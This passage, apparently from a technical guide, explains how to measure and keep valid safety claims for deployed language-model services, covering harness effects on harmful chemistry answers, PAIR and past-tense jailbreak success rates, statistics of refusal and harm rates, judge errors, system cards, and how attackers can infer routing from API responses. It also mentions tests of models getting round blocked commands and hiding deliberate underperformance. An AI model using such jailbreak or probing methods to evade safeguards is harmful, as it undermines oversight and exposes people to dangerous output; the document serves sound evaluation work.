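| Filter on | 9% | 48% |

A tester who starts with both the filter and retries off would find that turning on retries alone has no effect, because nothing triggers them. With the filter on, removing retries lowers delivered harm from 48% to 9%.

Testing every combination of settings is usually impractical. Five parts with two settings each have 32 combinations, and running 400 requests once on each would take 12,800 answers. Testing the normal setup and five variants that each change one part would take 2,400. The tester can then add combinations that users commonly meet, such as the smaller model after a usage limit, the "regenerate" button after a fallback, or an agent that runs at a higher effort level.

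Testers should alternate between configurations over the same period. If a tester runs one configuration on Monday and another on Friday, a classifier update on Wednesday can look like an effect of the configuration. An outside tester can usually change the route, effort level and fallback but can't turn off the developer's classifiers. To compare results with and without the classifiers, the developer has to run the test or give the tester special access.

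### A test of science agents

*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) uses this kind of comparison to study agent harnesses, the software that gives a model its instructions, context and tools, and decides when to call it again. The study tested four GPT models alone and inside five science harnesses. Each system received the same 50 requests for ways to make a chemical more harmful, for example more toxic or corrosive.

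The researchers sent each request three times at temperature 0.6. The table gives GPT-5.2's results for requests that contained no attempt to get round its safety training.

| System | Refusal rate | Average harmful-output rate | Harmful-output rate at three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 98.7% | 1.3% | 2% |
| STELLA | 95.3% | 0.7% | 2% |
| CACTUS | 82.0% | 1.3% | 4% |
| ChemToolAgent | 84.0% | 15.3% | 20% |
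| Biomni | 78.0% | 16.0% | 24% |
| DrugAgent | 18.7% | 50.0% | 72% |

The same model produced harmful answers to between 2% and 72% of requests within three attempts, depending on the harness. Refusal rates alone would have been a poor guide to harmful output. CACTUS and ChemToolAgent refused at similar rates, but ChemToolAgent's average harmful-output rate was more than ten times as high.

DrugAgent had a much smaller effect on harmful output with a newer model, GPT-6-Luna. It reduced the refusal rate from 46.0% to 8.7%, but the harmful-output rate at three attempts stayed at 4%. The other answers that weren't refusals may have been incomplete or technically wrong. Lee and colleagues caution against relying on technical errors for protection, since better models will make fewer of them.

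Testers could reach opposite conclusions about STELLA depending on whether they reported the average harmful-output rate or the share of requests that produced a harmful answer at least once in three attempts. When the researchers rephrased the requests in the past tense, STELLA lowered GPT-5.6-Luna's average rate from 26.7% to 22.7% but raised the three-attempt rate from 36% to 40%. Harmful answers became less frequent but were spread over more requests. With 50 requests, either difference could be due to chance.

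#### Adaptive attacks and missing causes

The researchers also used PAIR, an automated attack that rewrites each request in response to the model's earlier answers. It succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-5.5 alone and on 38% to 60% inside the five harnesses. The 2% figure is surprisingly low, because simply rephrasing the requests in the past tense got GPT-5.5 alone to answer 26% of them harmfully within three attempts. An adaptive attack would normally do at least as well, so part of the gap between the model and the harnesses may reflect an unusually weak search against the model alone. The researchers ran PAIR only once per system because of the cost.

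They then turned off individual parts of two harnesses to look for a cause. With GPT-5.5, PAIR's success rate against STELLA was 54% with everything on, 52% without external tools and 56% without memory. Removing Biomni's tools raised PAIR's success rate against it from 56% to 60%. With 50 requests, these differences are too small to distinguish from chance. They also could not turn off STELLA's code interpreter, because STELLA uses it to write its final answer. If the parts of a harness depend on one another, changing one at a time can show that the harness as a whole matters without revealing why.

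Measuring accuracy on science questions could not replace the safety test. ChemToolAgent raised GPT-5.2's score on 50 GPQA questions from 62% to 68% and DrugAgent lowered it to 28%, but both made harmful answers much more common.

### Report the average, the flip rate and the rate after retries

Suppose 1% of requests always get a harmful answer, 8% get a harmful answer half the time, and the rest never do. The average harmful-output rate is 5%. Over five runs, the flip rate, meaning the share of requests that get both harmful and harmless answers, is 7.5%. The share of requests that get at least one harmful answer is 7% with two attempts and 8.5% with four.

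The number of attempts in a test should match the service's retry rule. If the service retries once after a refusal, the tester should report the rate at two attempts. A service that tries three fallback models after the requested one allows up to four attempts, but the formulas for repeated attempts don't apply because they assume the same model each time. The tester should instead run the whole sequence and judge the answer that reaches the user. Users may also resend a request by hand, so the report should give one rate for the service's own retries and another for a stated number of user attempts.

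### How many requests and how many runs

An average varies between tests because the tester might have chosen different requests and because the same request can get a different answer. With n requests and r runs of each, its standard error is

√((V_b + V_w / r) / n)

where V_b is the variance between requests in their chance of a harmful answer, and V_w is the average variance between runs of the same request. In the example with an average of 5%, V_b is 0.0275 and V_w is 0.020.

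| Design | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 requests, one run each | 400 | 1.09 points |
| 400 requests, ten runs each | 4,000 | 0.86 points |
| 1,000 requests, four runs each | 4,000 | 0.57 points |
| 4,000 requests, one run each | 4,000 | 0.34 points |

Ten runs of the same 400 requests cost ten times as much as one run and reduce the standard error by only about a fifth. Even unlimited runs could not bring it below 0.83 points, because the error from the choice of requests would remain. Spending the same money on new requests reduces the standard error much more. A single answer often gives the wrong impression of a borderline request, as Larsen found, but these errors mostly average out over hundreds of requests.

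Measuring the flip rate and the rate at k attempts still requires running each request more than once. Running 1,000 requests four times each gives a reasonably precise average and a rate at up to four attempts.

A common mistake is to treat 4,000 answers to 400 requests as 4,000 independent results, which would give a standard error of 0.34 points instead of 0.86. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the standard errors in their study cover variation across three runs of the same 50 requests, but not the choice of requests. For ChemToolAgent with GPT-5.2, the published standard error is 1.8 points. The 23 harmful answers came from ten requests, which implies a standard error of about 4.5 points if the result is meant to apply to similar chemistry requests.

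#### Estimating the variances from a pilot

A tester can estimate V_b and V_w from a small pilot, running perhaps 100 requests five times each and calculating q, the share of runs that produce a harmful response, for each request. V_w is the average of q(1 − q) × r/(r − 1), where r is the number of runs per request. V_b is the variance of the q values minus V_w/r.

The main test should keep requests that passed the pilot as well as those that failed. In the example, a one-run pilot would find harmful answers to 5% of requests. Retesting only those would give a harmful-answer rate of 60% and miss half of the requests that sometimes get a harmful answer. Requests selected this way are useful for studying retries or settings, but their average doesn't describe the original set.

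#### Comparing two configurations

A comparison is more precise when both configurations receive the same requests. With two separate sets of 400 requests and one run each, the standard error of the difference is 1.54 points. With the same 400 requests and no real difference between the configurations, the variation between requests cancels out, and the standard error falls to √(2 × 0.020 / 400), or 1.0 point. Ten runs per configuration reduce it to 0.32 points. Repeated runs are therefore much more useful for comparing configurations than for estimating one service's average.

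### When a test finds no failures

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%, and it is close to 3/n.

| Independent trials with no failures | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in a million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

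Even 3,000 clean results are compatible with a failure rate of up to one in a thousand, which could mean many harmful answers in a large service. Lowering that bound to one in ten thousand would take 30,000 clean results.

The trials also have to be independent. Running 300 requests ten times each gives 3,000 answers, but if some requests always fail and the rest never do, the repeats add no information. The bound on the share of requests that always fail would still be 1%, the same as if each request had been run once.

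The bound applies only to similar requests, meaning those drawn in the same way as the test set. It does not cover an attacker who keeps rewriting a request until it works, and the PAIR results show that such an attacker's success rate can be very different.

### Allow for errors by the judge

A judge can mislabel harmless answers as harmful and miss answers that are harmful. If it catches a share s of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, the observed rate is R = hs + (1 − h)f, where h is the true rate. Rearranging gives

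h = (R − f) / (s − f)

If the observed rate R is 5%, the detection rate s is 90% and the false-alarm rate f is 2%, the true rate is about 3.4%. If f is instead 5%, false alarms could account for the entire observed rate. For rare harms, even a small error in f can affect the estimate more than the number of requests does.

To estimate the judge's errors, people need to review both flagged and unflagged answers without knowing the judge's labels or which configuration produced them. Suppose the judge flags 200 of 4,000 answers. Reviewers check all 200 and agree that 120 are harmful. They also check a random 400 of the 3,800 unflagged answers and find two harmful ones, which suggests about 19 among all 3,800. The corrected estimate is 139 harmful answers, or 3.5%.

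This estimate is uncertain because the review found so few misses. Two in 400 is consistent with about 2 to 68 harmful answers among the 3,800, so the overall rate could be about 3.1% to 4.7% from the review's uncertainty alone. Checking only the flagged answers would have given 3.0% and would not have shown this uncertainty. Missed harmful answers also weaken a result with no failures. If the judge catches only 80% of harmful answers, the upper bound on the harmful-answer rate after 3,000 trials rises from 0.1% to 0.125%.

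The correction should be calculated separately for each served model and type of request, because a judge's error rate may depend on the style or subject of an answer. Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Lee and colleagues used three judging methods, but GPT-5.5 ran all three and was also one of the models tested. They recommend that experts check whether the harmful answers are technically correct. A language model judging chemistry answers may label a confident but useless answer as harmful, or miss a dangerous one.

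## Writing a safety claim and keeping it valid after changes

A test result describes one configuration of a service at the time of the test. To rely on it later, the operator has to explain what it shows about safety and watch for changes that could invalidate it. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and rail do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

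*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay on earlier system cards, proposes a useful check of whether an outside reader can follow the argument from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards, and finally to the remaining risk. A refusal rate alone isn't enough for this, because it leaves out what happens to the requests the service answers.

### An example claim

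Suppose a company wants to claim that its coding assistant rarely supplies malware. The company might write, "In version 12 of the service, fewer than 1% of malware requests from ordinary users get a harmful answer within three attempts." The table gives the details, which are all hypothetical.

| Part of the claim | Content |
|---|---|
| Harm and use | Working malware, in answers to English requests typed by users with ordinary accounts |
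| Outside the claim | Uploaded files, long conversations, and attackers who keep rewriting a request |
| Configuration | Version 12: one main model at medium effort and default sampling settings, developer's classifiers on, one named fallback model, one host, no other retries |
| Test | 1,000 requests, each sent three times in new conversations |
| Result | 4 requests got a harmful answer in at least one attempt, a rate of 0.4% |
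| Confidence bound | The 95% upper bound on the rate at three attempts is 0.91% |
| Void if | The model, effort level, sampling settings, router, fallback model, host, classifiers or retry rule changes, or 90 days pass |

The company has to justify the 1% limit separately. If the assistant receives 2,000 malware requests a month, the limit allows up to 20 of them to succeed. The company could argue that this is acceptable because the answers would add little to what an attacker could easily find elsewhere.

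The bound accounts for random variation in which requests and runs were sampled, but not for the judge's mistakes. If the judge misses one in ten of the requests that got a harmful answer, the bound rises to 0.91% / 0.9 = 1.01%, and the claim fails.

A margin this thin also makes the claim hard to renew. A new test on 1,000 fresh requests would support it only if there were four failures or fewer, and a service whose true rate was still 0.4% would fail that test about 37% of the time. With 3,000 requests, up to 20 failures are allowed, and the same service would pass about 99% of the time. The company should therefore consider later tests when choosing the size of the first.

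### How one change can break the claim

In the example, a request counts as a failure if at least one of three attempts produces a harmful answer. The classifiers block 800 of the 1,000 requests, and the fallback model answers these with two failures. The main model answers the other 200, also with two failures. Each row of the next table changes one part of the service.

| Change | Effect on the 1,000 requests | Rate at three attempts |
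|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.4% |
| Router | 50 of the main model's 200 requests go to a smaller model that fails on 20% | 1.35% |
| Fallback model | The new one fails on 2% of blocked requests | 1.8% |
| Host | A compressed copy of the main model fails on 5% of requests instead of 1% | 1.2% |
| Classifier threshold | The classifiers block only 600, and the main model fails on 6% of the extra 200 it receives | 1.55% |

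The effect of a new threshold is especially hard to predict, because the main model never answered the requests that the classifiers blocked in the original test. If the main model failed on only 1% of the extra requests, the overall rate would be 0.55%. The company can't tell which figure is right without a new test, so the old claim lapses.

Real models can differ by as much as the models in the table. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused adversarial prompts about high-risk biology 97.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for GPT-6 Sol and 73.8% for GPT-6 Luna. Moving these prompts from Astra to Luna would raise the failure rate from 2.7% to 26.2%. OpenAI chose prompts that had worked against earlier models and left its production safeguards off, so failure rates in ordinary use would be much lower.

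A fallback can change the reasoning settings along with the model. According to Anthropic, under the July 2026 version of the fallback feature, a Claude Sonnet 5.5 request that uses the "between_tools" thinking mode runs with thinking disabled when it falls back to Claude Sonnet 5. Under the June version, the API rejects such a request unless the builder sets the thinking mode for Sonnet 5. The version of the fallback feature is therefore also part of the configuration.

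An operator can sometimes argue that an old result still holds after a change. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI treated its results for gpt-5-thinking as strong proxies for gpt-5-thinking-pro, which runs the same model with extra parallel computation, and did not repeat the evaluations. That saves money, but parallel computation can produce several candidate answers, and the method of choosing among them could favour refusals or compliance. A small test of gpt-5-thinking-pro would have made the argument more convincing.

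### What recent system cards disclose

Builders depend on the developer's documents for some of the evidence in a safety case. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google presented this evidence in different ways.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI ran its main tests on challenging prompts "on the model without system-level safeguards", so the results describe the model and not the service. A table of jailbreak results shows that Astra refused 91.5% of cyber prompts (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0% (53.9% to 64.1%). In a separate post on Astra, OpenAI gives the same two percentages in a sentence that omits the intervals and the fact that production safeguards were off.

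The card also covers repeated attempts. In tests with attackers who adapt over several turns, the model "succeeds only if it avoids unsafe assistance across all n attempts", so its score is 100% minus the harmful-output rate at n attempts. When malicious instructions were hidden in content that an agent reads, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 8.5% of scenarios for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

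The description of the fixed set of jailbreak prompts doesn't include the temperature or the number of runs per prompt, so an assessor can't tell whether the interval allows for variation between runs. OpenAI does report using three samples per question in a different test, which measures whether models can hide deliberate underperformance.

Some results measure the model with its safeguards. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that Astra's safeguarded configuration refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1%. In its description of its misuse monitors, OpenAI says they block harmful content and does not mention a fallback model.

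A safety claim about OpenAI's models should also specify the type of account. OpenAI can make the model refuse more for accounts that seem risky. It relaxes the limits for verified security professionals in its Daybreak Blue programme, and Astra's completion rate for proof-of-concept exploits then rises from 2.4% to 92%.

OpenAI may move an account that repeatedly triggers its monitors to "a more restrictive blocking configuration". A tester who sends 1,000 malware requests from one account might therefore measure a stricter service than ordinary users get. Sending the requests in random order and comparing refusals early and late in the test can help reveal such a switch.

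The claim should also name the interface it applies to. OpenAI's new monitoring for misaligned actions, such as an agent deleting files without permission, doesn't cover Astra in the Chat Completions API. For some requests in the newer Responses API, the monitoring can send an alert but can't pause the conversation.

#### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's September 2026 system card describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as "two configurations of our latest and most capable large language model". Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so a result for one configuration can't be used as a result for the other.

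Comparisons can still mix up Mythos and Fable. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch table used Mythos for Claude's scores on some cybersecurity tasks and disclosed this in a footnote. Using Mythos is reasonable for comparing what the models can do, since Fable's classifiers might block the tasks, but a buyer choosing between the public products needs Fable's results.

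Google DeepMind's August 2026 model card for *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more on known limitations. In the newer card, Google also says it has "recently strengthened the mitigations across Frontier Safety", but doesn't explain in that passage what changed. Google DeepMind publishes full evaluation results in separate safety reports and summarises them in the cards. An assessor may therefore need several documents for one model.

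Most entries in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index have a single date, for publication or the latest update, and the entries for Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 have none. Assessors should save a dated copy of every document they rely on, because a later edit could change the evidence behind their claim.

| Developer | What the documents disclose | What an assessor should ask |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safeguards off in the main refusal tests, some confidence intervals, results over repeated attempts | Temperature, runs per prompt, and results for the same prompts with classifiers on |
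| Anthropic | Two configurations with different safeguards; the served model and each attempt in API responses | Which configuration produced each score, and which default fallback is in use |
| Google | Limitations and mitigations, partly through an earlier card and separate safety reports | Sampling settings, number of runs, which safeguards were on, any fallback, and what has changed since the earlier card |

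### Legal duties when a model changes

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, it asks signatories to evaluate them under conditions that match their expected use, including the tools and software around them. Signatories also commit to updating their report on a model when something materially undermines their reasons for accepting its risks. A change in the model's capabilities, or in how other systems use it, can do this.

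California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

These duties concern severe risks and fall mainly on the model's developer. The developer's compliance may not cover the router, host or retry rule used by a company that builds a product on the model. Whether a new classifier threshold counts as a material change or a substantial modification is a legal question, and the answer may depend on how much risk the threshold adds. The conditions that void the example claim are deliberately stricter, because even a small change can make a measurement out of date.

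### Give each configuration a version

The operator can keep a claim tied to its evidence by giving each configuration a version number and logging that number with every answer. Besides the settings and models that a tester records, the version should cover the account type, the API and the settings of each fallback model.

The test needs a version number too. In September 2026, OpenAI slightly updated its test of whether a model tries to get round a blocked command. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs in the original results and 7.3% in the updated ones. Someone who missed the update might conclude that the model had become worse. OpenAI also corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had configured the evaluation wrongly.

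### Rerun the same borderline requests

After each change, the operator should rerun a fixed set of borderline requests. Small changes in the model or its settings affect the responses to these requests most, so rerunning them gives an early warning.

How small a change they can reveal depends on the number of requests, n, and the number of runs, r, before and after the change. If V_w is the average variance between runs of the same request, the standard error of the difference in refusal rates is

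√(2V_w / (n × r))

A change about 2.8 times the standard error has an 80% chance of being statistically significant at the 5% level. The table uses 200 borderline requests and assumes V_w is 0.15.

| Runs per request, before and after | Total answers | Standard error | Change detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 3.9 points | 10.9 points |
| 5 | 2,000 | 1.7 points | 4.9 points |
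| 20 | 8,000 | 0.9 points | 2.4 points |

With five runs, the operator would usually notice if the refusal rate fell from 50% to 45%, but not if it fell to 48%.

Because opposite changes can cancel out in the average, the operator should compare the results for each request as well. With 200 comparisons at the 5% level, up to about ten could look significant by chance. Extra runs of those requests can show which changes are real.

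The operator can't use the rerun to renew the claim, because the 0.4% rate comes from a different set of requests. A five-point fall in refusals of borderline requests shows that the full test is worth repeating soon, but not how far the 0.4% rate has moved. The operator should also run the borderline set on a schedule, perhaps weekly, because the developer or host may change something without notice.

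### Release changes in stages and count refusals

A staged release sends a small share of traffic to the new configuration while the rest stays on the old one. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day and its classifier normally blocks 2% of them. A trial on 1% of traffic would include about 20 blocked requests a day. If that number rose to 40, the increase would be unlikely to be due to chance, and the operator could stop the release.

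Such a trial can easily miss harmful answers, because 1,000 ordinary requests may contain no dangerous ones. Anthropic's usual checks, which include a trial of this kind, did not catch the server faults of August 2025. The operator therefore needs both the trial and the fixed tests.

Monitoring has to continue after the release. Since classifier refusals don't show up as server errors, Anthropic recommends recording one event for each refusal and another for each answer from a fallback model, and setting an alert on the gap between the two counts.

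The next table shows why both counts are useful. It covers a hypothetical day with 100,000 requests and leaves out later turns that go straight to the fallback model.

| | Usual day | Fallback model overloaded | Stricter classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server errors reported to the builder | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Requests blocked on the main model | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Answers from the fallback model | 1,600 | 600 | 3,200 |
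| Refusals that reach users | 400 | 1,400 | 800 |

Server errors stay at 50 in all three cases. When the fallback model is overloaded, it gives fewer answers, and refusals rise by the same number. When the classifier becomes stricter, fallback answers and refusals both rise. Because refusals increase in both cases, counting them alone would not identify the cause.

Two details of Anthropic's API can distort these counts. If every model in the chain refuses, the record still contains an entry for the last fallback model, so a script has to check the stop reason before counting a fallback answer. The marker where one model hands over to another also contains the block's category, if it has one. A tester who can't find the category in a tool such as Inspect should check the raw response before resending the request.

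Neither count includes refusals that a model writes as ordinary text. To track those, the operator needs a judge to label a regular sample of answers.

### Pinning a configuration or accepting updates

An operator who pins a configuration keeps its parts fixed until the next planned test, which keeps the safety claim valid for longer and makes it easier to trace the cause of problems. Anthropic's option to name fallback models lets a builder restrict fallbacks to models it has already tested. Pinning also protects users from sudden increases in needless refusals. Mercor, for example, attributed a drop in coding scores to a new cybersecurity classifier.

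But a pinned safeguard stays vulnerable to attacks that people discover later. Before Astra's release, OpenAI's red-teamers found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then added protections. If builders could keep the old safeguards for another three months, attackers could use those jailbreaks during that time.

It makes sense for builders to pin the model version, effort level, fallback list, host and retry rule, where the provider allows it, but to let the developer update its classifiers quickly. Builders should treat each classifier update as a new version and rerun the borderline requests. This works only if the developer announces updates, with at least the date and the type of harm affected. Builders have a good reason to ask for advance notice if a needless refusal could do serious harm, as in a product that helps hospitals respond to cyberattacks.

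### Publishing routing rules or keeping them private

Assessors can test a service more thoroughly if they know which requests go to which model. Users also have an interest in knowing, as the objections to ChatGPT's safety routing showed. Secrecy can also damage trust, as it did when Anthropic briefly hid one of Claude Fable 5's safeguards from users.

The case for secrecy is that an attacker who knows the exact trigger can word a request to avoid it. In support of this, OpenAI reports that seeing the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies gave its red-teamers a significant advantage in finding weaknesses. Its public summary of Astra's safeguards leaves out details that might help attackers.

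Keeping the routing secret protects less when the service reveals its decisions. Anthropic's API returns which model served a request and usually the category of a block, so an attacker can learn part of the routing by sending many variants of a request. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, which makes this more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

Developers can publish the types of request that trigger a switch, the models that may answer and the date of each change. These details are useful to every assessor and reveal little about how to avoid detection. Exact thresholds and detection prompts are more useful to attackers, so developers can share those privately with vetted testers. OpenAI gave four outside red-teaming organisations feedback on which stage of its safeguards had blocked a request. A safety claim that relies on private details should name who checked them, so that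 readers know whose judgement they are trusting.
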